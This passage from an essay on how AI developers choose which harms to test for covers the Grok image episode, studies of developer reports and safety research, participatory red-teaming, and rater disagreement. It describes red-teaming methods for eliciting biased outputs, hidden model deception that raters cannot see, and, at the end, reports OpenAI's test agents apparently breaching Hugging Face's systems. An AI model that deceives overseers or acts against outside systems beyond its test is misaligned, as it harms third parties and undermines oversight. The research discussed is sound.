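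With a sample of this size, chance would move the total by only about 30,000 either way. Classifier mistakes and the definition of "sexualised" could change it more. The totals count images rather than real people who had not agreed to them. Even if the number of such people were a small fraction of the total, it would still be very large.

Governments reacted quickly. xAI restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added further limits after the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called it disgusting and shameful. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, a digest of press coverage. The victims therefore had some influence, through politicians and the press, but only after strangers had seen the pictures. One victim was a schoolgirl whose selfie Grok had turned into an image of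 her in a bikini.

The Grok episode shows that a harm can be immediate, easy to test for and enormous in number, yet probably still fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe. It also shows why testers should consider people who never use a product, since a survey of satisfied Grok users would have missed most of the problem. The episode is not direct evidence about OpenAI, whose criteria did not apply to Grok, and we cannot tell from it what xAI tested before launch.

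### What a place on the list changes

A listed harm can delay a developer's work and increase the computing power it needs. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach its highest threshold for cybersecurity. This evidence and the Hugging Face incident led the company to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and to keep its largest planned training run on hold. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. When OpenAI later concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, the framework required stronger safeguards.

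Harms off the list may still affect release. OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many harms below the framework's bar, and its system cards support this. It ran tests on self-harm and tests for users under 18 on GPT-6 Astra, and its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes a mental health benchmark. Bias is less visible. In the September GPT-6 Astra card, none of the nine chapters before the preparedness results has a heading for it.

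A more accurate premise would be that developers have not committed in advance to act on harms that are not on the list. They can decide that a problem is tolerable without having to explain that decision to the people the problem affects. The argument still holds with this correction, because it is mainly about who makes such decisions.

### What developers report and what researchers study

If developers' criteria leave out harms to people with little influence, the gap should show up in what developers publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. It looked for evaluations of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A subject scored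 0 if the report contained no evaluation of it and 3 if the evaluation was detailed enough for readers to understand it properly.

Developers scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluators scored 2.64. This comparison makes developers look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers searched for outside papers that evaluated these subjects, and such papers could hardly score 0. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, so a bad test can score well if it is reported in detail.

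The trend within developers' own reports can be measured without comparing two kinds of source. The average score on bias fell from 1.5 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 for those released in the second quarter of 2025, though it rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, the last in the data. Some quarters contain only a handful of models, so one or two companies can change the average substantially. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared successive models from individual companies, including Meta, Google and Anthropic.

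The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, who suggested why this happens. One, from a for-profit company, said of bias that "it's not a priority right now" and mentioned the political climate. The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies focus on toxic content because it could damage their reputation, and that bias is less closely tied to this risk.

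The interviews are the most direct evidence for the premise about influence, because insiders are describing their own reasons. Ten interviews cannot establish how a whole industry behaves, however, and the sample lacked people from smaller organisations and poorer countries. According to the interviewees, a harm receives attention when it threatens the developer. Content moderators are neither customers nor regulators, and only about 8% of developers' reports covered their working conditions. Outsiders cannot easily report on these conditions themselves, because only the developer knows whom it hired and what it paid them.

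Silva and Oduro looked for a similar gap in academic research. They collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and had language models classify each paper by its title and abstract. The first pass picked out likely papers on AI safety and AI ethics. The second pass dropped papers that treated the subject as a side issue, leaving 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics, and recorded the methods and harms in those that remained. They also specified beforehand which results would count against their expectations.

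Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. But only 11.3% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only in passing, and none named Black communities. About 1% of safety papers used data from human participants, compared with almost 10% of ethics papers.

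These figures are based on abstracts, and authors may discuss race in a paper without mentioning it in the abstract. The coding seems reasonably reliable on harm, since a second language model's coding matched the first's on 85% of papers. Definitions are a bigger problem, because Silva and Oduro assign social bias in language models to ethics unless the authors treat it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. They acknowledge that this makes part of their result "true by construction", so they added measures that do not depend on the label, such as the vocabulary that authors use. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms.

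The 11.3% figure is also weak because the coding rules do not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A paper on how to stop someone from killing a million people with a virus could therefore fall into the other 88.7%. The figure shows how rarely safety researchers write about particular groups and everyday injuries, but it does not show that they are indifferent to human life.

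Surprisingly few safety papers, however, were about catastrophe. Only 28 dealt mainly with dangerous capabilities, biological risk, scheming and deception by models, or methods for controlling untrustworthy models. This is a low estimate, because some of the 422 papers on red-teaming presumably also addressed catastrophic risks. The sample also left out industry reports, where developers publish much of this work. But interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming and alignment training together made up 72% of safety papers. Research on catastrophic risks such as bioweapons therefore does not explain why there is so little research on bias at these conferences.

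Silva and Oduro draw a bolder conclusion, that whether a harm is classed as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed and not on how severe the harm is. Their data do not establish this. A paper about a model's internal workings may leave out race simply because it discusses no group of people at all. They have better evidence in several papers which found that safety measures themselves can do harm. Toxicity filters and alignment training, for example, can work against speakers of African-American English. The researchers who found this presented their work as ethics, so a safety team that read only safety papers might never learn that its own filter had this effect.

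Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, offer one explanation for such gaps. They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random on the same network.

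The separation is real but less complete than it appears from the overall figure of 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers. Of those with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed, meaning their work matched terms from both fields. The overall figure is also higher than those for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%), so it probably includes many collaborations among mixed authors. Researchers can also read each other's work without writing papers together.

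Even so, the pattern resembles the case of the Paleoindian hunters, in which archaeologists paid too little attention to colleagues with different evidence. If the people who design safety tests seldom work with the people who document discrimination, they may unintentionally leave discrimination off their lists of harms.

### Whether severity justifies the present priorities

Defenders of the present priorities can accept most of this and reply that harms should be chosen by severity. OpenAI explains its high bar by saying that the most severe risks should receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". Google DeepMind (2025) similarly says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who put it more bluntly when he said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease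 to even matter".

The objection also applies to harms short of extinction. Suppose that a testing programme lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people by 0.1 percentage points. On average it saves 10,000 lives, which is more than most bias tests could save. The deaths would also be irreversible, whereas a developer can correct a biased model later. Marginalised people would probably die in disproportionate numbers, since they tend to have worse housing and medical care. Preventing pandemics therefore matters to oppressed people, and the relevance guideline itself gives testers a reason to work on it.

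This is a powerful argument, and anyone who wants developers to stop testing for biological weapons in order to study bias has to answer it. It is not enough to point out that the figure of one in a thousand is invented, that nobody has a reliable one, and that the harm Grok did was certain. Uncertainty does not make a risk small, and a sensible person insures a house without knowing the exact chance of a fire.

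They could also question the measure of severity. Silva and Oduro take up Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues' point that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. OpenAI's definition covers deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, but gives no obvious weight to humiliation or to repeated losses suffered by the same people. This is a good reason to reconsider the definition, though only a very unusual definition would rank hiring bias above a pandemic.

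A more effective reply is that severity does not explain what developers and researchers do. If it did, there would probably be more than 28 papers on the gravest dangers, even allowing for work published elsewhere, and companies would not have cited reputation, product adoption and the political climate to Reuel and colleagues. Toxic language also gets much more testing than bias, and it is hard to believe that a rude reply is more severe than the loss of a job. Severity would justify different priorities from the current ones, so it cannot be used to defend them.

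Severity also helps a developer decide which harms to measure first, but not where to stop. A hospital treats heart attacks before broken wrists, but it still treats the wrists. The objection from severity is therefore strong against measuring other harms instead of catastrophic ones, but weak against measuring them as well. Replacing the tests for catastrophic harms would require someone to show that catastrophes are unlikely or that testing for them is useless, and the evidence here shows neither. Adding tests for other harms requires only that those harms matter and that the tests are affordable.

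The two kinds of testing compete to some extent. Developers have limited money and computing power and little time before a launch, as SecureBio's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra suggest. But the tests need different experts, since a virologist would not otherwise be auditing a hiring tool, and checking whether a model will undress a person in a photograph costs very little compared with monitoring that adds 20% to a computing bill. There is no simple trade-off in research either. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers while safety papers multiplied, although the ethics share slipped to 4.2% at the machine learning and language conferences.

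Some researchers want AI safety and AI ethics to work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish confrontation, disengagement and peaceful coexistence from "critical bridging", in which safety and ethics researchers work on shared problems. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to break its safeguards and treats groups fairly. Such a test could catch a filter that blocks ordinary speech in African-American English along with dangerous requests. However, ethics researchers would have to make their demands more precise, since engineers complain, sometimes rightly, that they cannot work out from a call for "justice" what to build.

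The case for measuring more is strongest for harms like the Grok images, where a cheap test before release could prevent immediate and lasting injury. The case is less simple for hiring, because the effect on applicants depends partly on how an employer uses the model. A developer can check whether the model prefers some names or dialects, but employers would have to test as well.

The argument supports requiring developers to give reasons for leaving a harm off the list, and allowing the people who would suffer it to challenge those reasons before release. It does not show that affected people should draw up the list themselves. Legislators or regulators could add other harms, as the law has already brought manipulation back into one of OpenAI's frameworks. Affected people may also disagree about what to test, or overlook dangers that nobody has yet experienced. And critics worry that choosing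 questions for political reasons will distort the answers.

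## Experience: whether affected people notice harms that others miss

Wylie's guideline on experience asks researchers to start from the lives of the people a problem affects. One reason to follow it in AI testing is that people who have lived with a harm may notice it when others do not. That reason contains three claims, and evidence for one may do nothing for the others:

- Affected people suggest harms that nobody else lists.
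- They elicit those harms from a model more effectively.
- They judge more accurately whether an output is harmful.

To test the claim about suggestion, researchers could ask affected people and otherwise similar outsiders to list harms separately, then check which harms listed by only one group appear in models' answers. For elicitation, both groups would attack the same model under the same conditions, and judges who did not know who had written each attack would count the successes. Judgement is harder to test, because someone has to establish who is right. If members of a group rate an answer 4 out of 5 for harm and outsiders rate it 2, either could be mistaken, or they could disagree about what should count as harm. To show that members judge harm more accurately, researchers need evidence of harm that does not come from the ratings, such as what happened to people who followed the model's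 advice.

### Suggesting harms

*WinoQueer* (2023) is a benchmark, or standard test, for bias against LGBTQ+ people, based on a large survey of LGBTQ+ people. Its developers found substantial bias in the models of the time. Further training on tweets by queer people generally reduced the bias more than further training on news about queer issues, and the developers concluded that direct input from a community is valuable. This may be right, but the tweets and the survey answers both came from queer people, so the tweets may have helped partly because they resembled the test. The survey also cannot show which prejudices straight people would have left out, because it included only LGBTQ+ people.

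In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) describe a more elaborate project at Microsoft. More than 100 disabled people took part in five online workshops, and disabled contributors then worked with red-teamers to agree on twelve categories of harm. The contributors could veto any category that meant nothing to the people it concerned. The final list includes pity, encouraging people to hide a disability, and reinforcing a harmful pattern of thought. The team gave each of three models 175 prompts, and raters with disabilities judged the 525 responses. About 24% of the responses counted as harmful after a fifth rater resolved disagreements.

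One prompt asked how a blind person can cook an egg without seeing it, and the team describes a harmful answer that advises touching the hot pan. Any sighted person can tell what is wrong with this advice, but a sighted tester might never have thought of the question. In another prompt, someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. A long list could make the fear worse, even though it looks like a good answer. Recognizing this takes some knowledge of agoraphobia, which a psychiatrist may have without ever having been afraid to go out.

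Kim and colleagues argue that people with lived experience notice harms that standard evaluation misses. Their main comparison is with two automated filters, OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate-speech classifier, which flagged 1% and 2% of the roughly 124 harmful responses. But these filters look for content such as hate and threats, and dangerous cooking advice contains neither. The result shows that developers need a different kind of test, though it doesn't show that non-disabled testers would miss these harms if they had the same list of categories. The professional red-teamers had noticed several of the same patterns as the workshop participants. The authors disclose that they all served as raters, so some of the same people defined the harms and judged whether the models had caused them.

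Testers can act on the claim about suggestion even though nobody has tested it properly. They can prompt a model to see whether a suggested harm occurs, whoever suggested it, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few prompts. A developer needs to know only that its own testers had not thought of the egg, not whether outsiders could have.

### Eliciting harms

In January 2024, researchers at Google tested whether people are better at red-teaming a model for harms to their own group (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues 2024, *STAR*). They gave 225 red-teamers randomly generated instructions that specified which rule to make the model break, how hard to push and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target by race, gender or both. The red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations. Members of the targeted group were meant to make half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders the other half.

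Weidinger and colleagues expected members of the targeted group to know the stereotypes about it better and so to write more realistic attacks. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of their conversations and outsiders in 29%. When the researchers counted a breach of any rule, the figures were 41% for members and 35% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant. If anything, the design should have favoured members, because most of the judges were members too and presumably found similar things offensive.

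The study may still have hidden an advantage. The instructions specified what everyone should attack, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such tight instructions can make it harder for experts to use their expertise. Success rates also do not measure realism, since an attack can work without resembling anything a real bigot would type.

Disabled participants in the DisaBench workshops described four ways of drawing out harmful answers. One was to ask, from an employer's point of view, why people with a certain disability should not do a job. Anyone who hears about this method can use it, so members of an affected group may be able to improve outsiders' attacks without making the attacks themselves. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 graduates of low-prestige Korean universities turned discrimination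 they had faced into attacks, but the study had no outsiders to compare them with. STAR's is therefore the only controlled comparison, and it gives no good reason to think that members are better attackers.

### Judging outputs

The *DICES Dataset* (2023) recorded how a varied pool of people rated the safety of chatbot replies. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, 173 people from the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with an average of 72 responses per question. In one conversation, a user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. One person might find this considerate and another might find it cold, without either being mistaken. Ratings like these can show that two populations differ, but not that one is better at noticing harm.

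STAR found that members of the targeted groups judged the model to have definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) The difference came mainly from hate speech, where members found a breach in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. The gap on stereotypes was three percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

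The raters' reasons are more informative. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more inclined to excuse an answer with a disclaimer. A member who recognises an old insult in an indirect reference may well have noticed something that outsiders missed. But better perception would not settle whether a model should have to challenge an offensive remark, because that is a question about standards.

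STAR's instructions may also have influenced the ratings by leading raters to look harder for harm. Raters read that women, for example, are best placed to evaluate harassment of women, and that the raters were best suited to judge from the perspective of their own groups.

In a larger study, outsiders called posts about a group toxic more often than the group's members did. If finding more harm were a sign of better perception, this would suggest that outsiders usually perceive better. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders clearly saw more harm in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Black people, but members saw more in posts about Asian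 people.

Some of this disagreement is chance, because three raters make a small panel. If every rater, whatever their group, had an 80% chance of calling a given post toxic, the majorities of two panels of three would still disagree about 19% of the time. But chance does not explain why outsiders were consistently harsher about some groups and more lenient about others.

Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when outsiders overlook something that members find harmful, and "amplified harm" when outsiders object to something that members find harmless. Both names fit only if the members are right. The researchers also use members' ratings as the correct answers when they test moderation software, which matched those ratings only 63.6% of the time on average. This is a reasonable way to test whether software reflects members' views, but it cannot show that members judge more accurately,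 because the scoring counts their ratings as correct by definition.

For some harms, this definition is close to the truth. If a remark humiliates someone, her reaction is part of the harm, and nobody else is in a better position to report it. Her report is much weaker evidence about other members of her group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, criticises comparisons between members and outsiders for hiding disagreement among members. The DisaBench raters all had experience of disability, but their agreement on whether responses to the prompts about pity were harmful was only 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, similarly warns against inferring an individual's ratings from their group's average.

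Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, compared how harmful people with and without relevant experience found 30 ambiguous posts. Half of the 104 participants had direct experience of the subject they judged, so that migrants, for example, rated posts about immigration. The researchers chose the posts because a reader with experience would plausibly understand them differently. People with experience found the posts more relevant to their own lives, but there was no significant difference between the two groups in how harmful they found them.

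Asking participants to reflect on their own lives made more difference than choosing them for their experience. Some participants in both groups, those chosen for their experience and those not, first talked to a chatbot about their lives and read a short account of what they had said. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who went straight to the posts. They also disagreed with one another more. In a sample of 24 participants, the share of explanations in which raters appealed to their own position rose from 21% to 51%. Participants not chosen for their experience often drew on a different kind of experience. When the posts were about gender, for example, they drew on their class or the region where they grew up.

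This fits Wylie's view that membership of a group does not by itself produce a standpoint, although a short talk with a chatbot falls well short of the shared, critical work she has in mind. The study was small, and its categories were crude, since any woman counted as having relevant experience for the gender posts. Participants who had just talked about their experience may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues reply that the ratings became more varied, whereas raters trying to please would have given more similar ratings. This only partly answers the objection, because some people try harder to please than others, which could also make ratings more varied.

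None of these studies had an independent record of the right answers. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had one, but for emotions rather than harm. The researchers asked 123 social media users to submit a total of 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions each post expressed. For each post, three raters shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three others differed from the writer in at least two of these. Raters were scored from 0 to 1, based on how many of the writer's emotions they found and how often their guesses were right. Similar raters scored 0.32 and the others 0.28. The difference was statistically significant, so similarity to the writer probably does help people recognize emotions correctly. But it helped only a little, and both groups misread the writers most of the time.

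### Language models in place of raters

Li and colleagues also gave the posts to five language models from 2024, which scored 0.40, higher than either group of people. The models found half of the emotions that authors had marked, while similar raters found 29%, and the models were right about as often as those raters when they named an emotion. Anyone choosing raters only for accuracy on this task would have chosen the models, and current models are much stronger.

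Telling a model to answer as a member of the affected group, a technique called persona prompting, has worked less well as a substitute for human raters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that it often failed for the groups it was supposed to represent. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared how five models described themselves when they played members of different groups. The results suggested that portrayals of marginalised groups tend to be less varied and possibly stereotypical.

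These findings are compatible with the models' success at reading emotions. A model reading a post can use the author's words as evidence, but a model playing a 60-year-old Muslim woman has little information beyond that label. Labels seem to add little even when a model also has the post, since Li and colleagues found that telling the models an author's age, gender and race improved their scores only marginally. A simulated group also cannot report recent experiences, such as hearing an insult that has just come into use.

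It would make more sense to let models do most of the rating and to use people where the models do badly. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations* takes roughly this approach, but acknowledges that models often do worst on groups that are already marginalised, so members of these groups end up doing more of the work.

### Eight raters in a hundred

Even if affected people do perceive a harm that others miss, a tester can lose this information by averaging it away. Take an invented example, in which 100 people rate a model's answer for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight of them belong to the group that the answer is about, and their average rating is 4.2. The other 92 give it an average of 1.8. The developer reviews any answer that scores 3 or more. The pooled mean is

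(8 × 4.2 + 92 × 1.8) / 100 = 1.99,

so nobody reviews the answer. Members would have to make up half of the raters before the pooled mean reached 3. A recruiter who carefully matched the raters to the general population would still get the same result for any small group.

The pooled mean is calculated correctly, but it estimates a typical rater's reaction to the answer, and the developer wanted to know whether the answer harms the people it is about.

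The choice of rule also matters when outsiders see more harm than group members do, as they often did in ModelCitizens. Suppose the answer contains a word that the group has reclaimed, so members rate the answer 1.8 and outsiders rate it 4.2. The table shows what five rules would do in each case.

| Rule | Members 4.2, outsiders 1.8 | Members 1.8, outsiders 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average all raters | 1.99, no review | 4.01, review |
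| Take a majority vote | No review | Review |
| Give the two sides equal weight | 3.00, review | 3.00, review |
| Use members' average only | 4.20, review | 1.80, no review |
| Review if either side reaches 3 | Review | Review |

If members are the better judges, only their average distinguishes the two cases correctly. But that average rests on eight people, and it becomes unreliable when a developer checks many groups at once. Suppose that 20 groups of eight people rate an answer, that the true average in every group is 2.5, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. Each group has about a 12% chance of reaching 3 by luck, so there is about a 92% chance that at least one will. A developer who reviewed every such answer would be reviewing nearly everything, and might stop taking the reviews seriously.

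Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that averaging and majority voting suppress relevant disagreement, and that a better formula will not solve the problem on its own. They do not think every minority view should be preserved. They also do not think recruiting more members of a group is enough, since members may not have developed the critical understanding that a standpoint requires. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups, although this raises the question of who may speak for a group. They also want raters to give reasons and to see the reasons of those who disagree.

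Raters' reasons can show whether a disagreement is about facts. If the eight raters explain that a phrase in the answer is code used by a racist movement, the other 92 can check this, and many would probably change their ratings. If the eight say only that they dislike the tone, the others learn how the answer comes across but have no reason to think they overlooked anything.

STAR used a version of this. When two raters differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, a third read their reasons and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three. Raters spent 1,622 hours on the 8,360 conversations, or about 12 minutes per conversation. This is practical for a few thousand conversations but not for millions, so a developer would have to save it for cases where groups clearly differ.

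Wylie describes an older example of researchers treating a minority's answers as error. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg based his account of moral development on interviews with boys. When girls gave answers that did not fit, he took this as a sign that they were maturing more slowly. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that the girls were reasoning about moral problems differently. Other feminists sharply criticised her theory, and she soon revised it. Even so, Kohlberg's method could not have shown whether the girls were maturing more slowly or his scale was flawed.

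### Whether oppression gives an advantage

The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about the systems that oppress them, because they have more relevant experience and stronger reasons to pay attention. But he thinks this advantage is mostly contingent, so an outsider who gathered the same evidence and cared as much could know as much, except perhaps about what being oppressed is like.

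A tester can accept all of this and still recruit affected people, because their advantage is real even if it is contingent. Someone who already knows how a screen reader works is immediately more useful than someone who could learn. Dror's view implies that other people, such as a nurse or a well-trained tester, might notice the same harms, and that a developer can legitimately rely on them.

Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* examines the knowledge-related reasons for seeking out evidence from oppressed people. ("Zetetic" means concerned with inquiry.) It leaves open whether moral reasons might justify something closer to full deference. An inquirer can also use a person's social position as a substitute for things the inquirer cannot observe, such as what the person has been through. Companies do this when they recruit raters by demographic group, and the results of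 Munir and colleagues suggest that the substitute can be rough.

Uma Narayan's point that oppression also deprives people of knowledge applies to AI. People denied a loan by an automated system know how the refusal affected them, but they may know nothing about the data or the threshold behind it. Because they may misjudge the cause of the harm, a tester who asked them how to repair the model would be asking the wrong people, or at least asking too early.

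Other critics worry about relativism. They argue that if each group has its own standards of evidence, people cannot settle disagreements between groups by argument, and the more powerful side will impose its view. Wylie replies that standpoint theory does not need separate standards. She agrees with the philosopher Kristen Intemann that it is compatible with a sophisticated empiricism, in which anyone who claims to know better has to show it. The eight raters in the example can do this by pointing to a coded phrase. When they report feeling insulted, they give evidence of the answer's effect, which others can weigh even if they don't share the feeling.

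Some critics reject feminist epistemology altogether as an excuse for politicising knowledge. Wylie thinks they don't explain why feminists so often found errors that competent colleagues had missed. Her reply is fair for anthropology and history, where the errors are documented, but there is much less evidence in AI evaluation. Studies there show that affected people bring different concerns to a test, and occasionally that they notice a little more. They have not yet shown that affected people are generally better judges of harm.

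### Harms that experience does not reveal

Some harms are invisible to the people who suffer them. A job applicant rejected by a biased model sees only one rejection and cannot tell whether the model's bias or a stronger candidate was responsible. Hofmann and colleagues found bias against speakers of African-American English by comparing a model's decisions about two dialects, which no individual applicant could have done. Experience might help a researcher choose which dialects to compare, but the researcher can find the bias only by comparing them.

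Experience also helps little in judging whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to build a weapon. Fazelpour and Fleisher rightly point out that red-teaming for biological threats benefits from several kinds of knowledge, including how malicious users work and what they can do. Experts may disagree about any of this, and a lone dissenter may be right. But the relevant differences are between a virologist, an intelligence analyst and a specialist in attacking models, not between social groups.

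Hidden deception by a model is harder still to detect. Victims of fraud may be quick to notice when a chatbot flatters or hurries them, which would be worth testing. But if a model successfully conceals what it is doing, its answers look normal to raters of any background. Testers have to examine records of what the model did, or its internal workings, instead.

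## Accountability: what evaluators owe to the people they affect

People can have a claim on a model's testers even if they have no special insight into its faults. If a model copies a woman's medical records during a security test that goes wrong, she probably can't help improve the test, but she is entitled to know what happened and to ask the testers to put it right. Wylie's guideline on accountability concerns claims of this kind, so it does not depend on whether experience makes people better judges of harm.

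A duty to explain decisions and respond to objections is definite only if it is clear who must answer, to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer is inadequate. If a boiler fails, for example, the landlord must answer to the tenant for the repair, and a court can enforce that duty.

Several common practices in AI testing look like accountability but lack part of it. OpenAI consults academics and government agencies about its list of severe risks, but consulting them does not commit the company to follow their advice or explain why it hasn't. The red-teamers in Google's STAR study participated in a test but had no say in what to test. In ModelCitizens, three members of a group rated each post about that group. This is a form of representation, but the group had not chosen the raters and could not replace them. Anthropic is transparent when it publishes a bad result in a system card,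 but a reader worried by the result has no right to a reply.

Microsoft's DisaBench project came closer by giving disabled contributors a veto over its categories of harm, so the team could not go on until the contributors were satisfied. But such a veto gives nobody a say in whether a developer releases a model that does badly on those categories.

Wylie's guideline applies to anyone affected by the research process or its outcomes, not just research subjects. In AI testing, it covers the testers, outsiders whom a test harms by accident, and people harmed by the model after its release. The minimum requirement, that research should not exploit anyone, applies to all three groups. The ideal of shared control makes little sense for the outsiders, most of whom would prefer not to be involved in the test.

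### The people who do the testing

The Korean study of participatory red-teaming measured how the work affects people who test a model for prejudices against their own group. *Jibangdae* is a derogatory Korean word for universities outside Seoul, and people who attended one face discrimination from employers and in dating. Kim and colleagues received 117 expressions of interest. They screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, excluded seven and gave them information about counselling, and selected 20 students and graduates. Each session lasted 120 to 150 minutes and paid $38, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour.

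The red-teaming took 45 minutes of that time. Participants tried to make ChatGPT or another chatbot produce stereotypes about *jibangdae*, and they completed psychological scales just before and after. They made 82 attacks and judged 52 successful.

Distress and negative feelings both rose sharply, on average by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also became more conscious of stigma, and their regard for their own group fell. Their self-esteem as individuals and their positive feelings did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One of them had a pounding heart and accepted the chatbot's insults. Another participant said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

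The study had no comparison group, so the distress may have come from reading insults about one's own university, from reading insults about anyone, or from doing a difficult task under observation. Answering questions about discrimination could also have made participants more conscious of it. The fall in regard for the group was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and would not be significant after correcting for the six main outcomes tested. The rise in distress is too large to dismiss, but the researchers took the second set of measurements before participants had rested and did not check on them weeks later, so it shows only how people felt immediately after the task.

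Many participants also valued the work. Fourteen wanted more time, and most were willing to do it again. One was hurt by the answers but proud of having obtained them. The participants were volunteers who had just attended a training session on why red-teaming matters, so other people might be less enthusiastic.

Kim and colleagues took their duties to participants seriously. An ethics board approved the study, participants could stop at any time with full pay, and researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Participants then rested and were debriefed, and for a week they could ask for free counselling. The researchers acknowledge that this much care would be hard to provide for a large commercial workforce, and the study could not show which safeguards helped.

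There is little research on the mental health of people who red-team for a living. Kim and colleagues cite research on moderators who review images of child sexual abuse, which found symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress at levels comparable to those of emergency workers. Red-teamers may have a harder task in one respect, because they have to imagine the abuse as well as look at it. The findings on moderators are a reason to study red-teamers, but they can't be used to estimate red-teamers' symptoms.

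It is also unclear who is accountable to these workers. Anthropic, for instance, recruits its crowd workers through outside platforms. If a worker has nightmares after a month of writing violent prompts, the platform can refer her to the developer that set the task, and the developer can refer her back to the platform that employs her. Neither is accountable unless one of them accepts her complaint. A developer could also publish what red-teamers earn and how long they work on disturbing material without revealing anything about its models.

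Developers could spare members of a targeted group some of the distress by having outsiders or an automated attacker write most of the abusive prompts, since outsiders seem to attack a model about as effectively as members do. Members could then suggest what to look for and judge a smaller number of answers. Some of Kim's participants would regret this change because attacking the chatbot made them feel capable, so it would be better to let members choose whether to write prompts.

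Kim and colleagues also suggest counting a chatbot's good answers as achievements. In their study, participants succeeded only when the chatbot insulted them. One man's attacks all failed, and he was ashamed of having tried so hard to make the chatbot agree that he was inferior.

Screening applicants for trauma is harder to get right, because it protects the people whom the work is most likely to hurt but may also exclude those whom discrimination has hurt most. A test that relies only on people who pass the screening could therefore underestimate the harm. Excluded applicants might still be able to contribute in a gentler way, such as by commenting on a list of harms without having to elicit any.

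### Outsiders harmed by a test

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each found that models had acted against real companies or people during tests of hacking ability. The people affected had not agreed to take part in the tests.

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company reported it to law enforcement and published a disclosure on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it detected suspicious activity on its own side on July 19. It informed Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside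 company until Hugging Face's disclosure.

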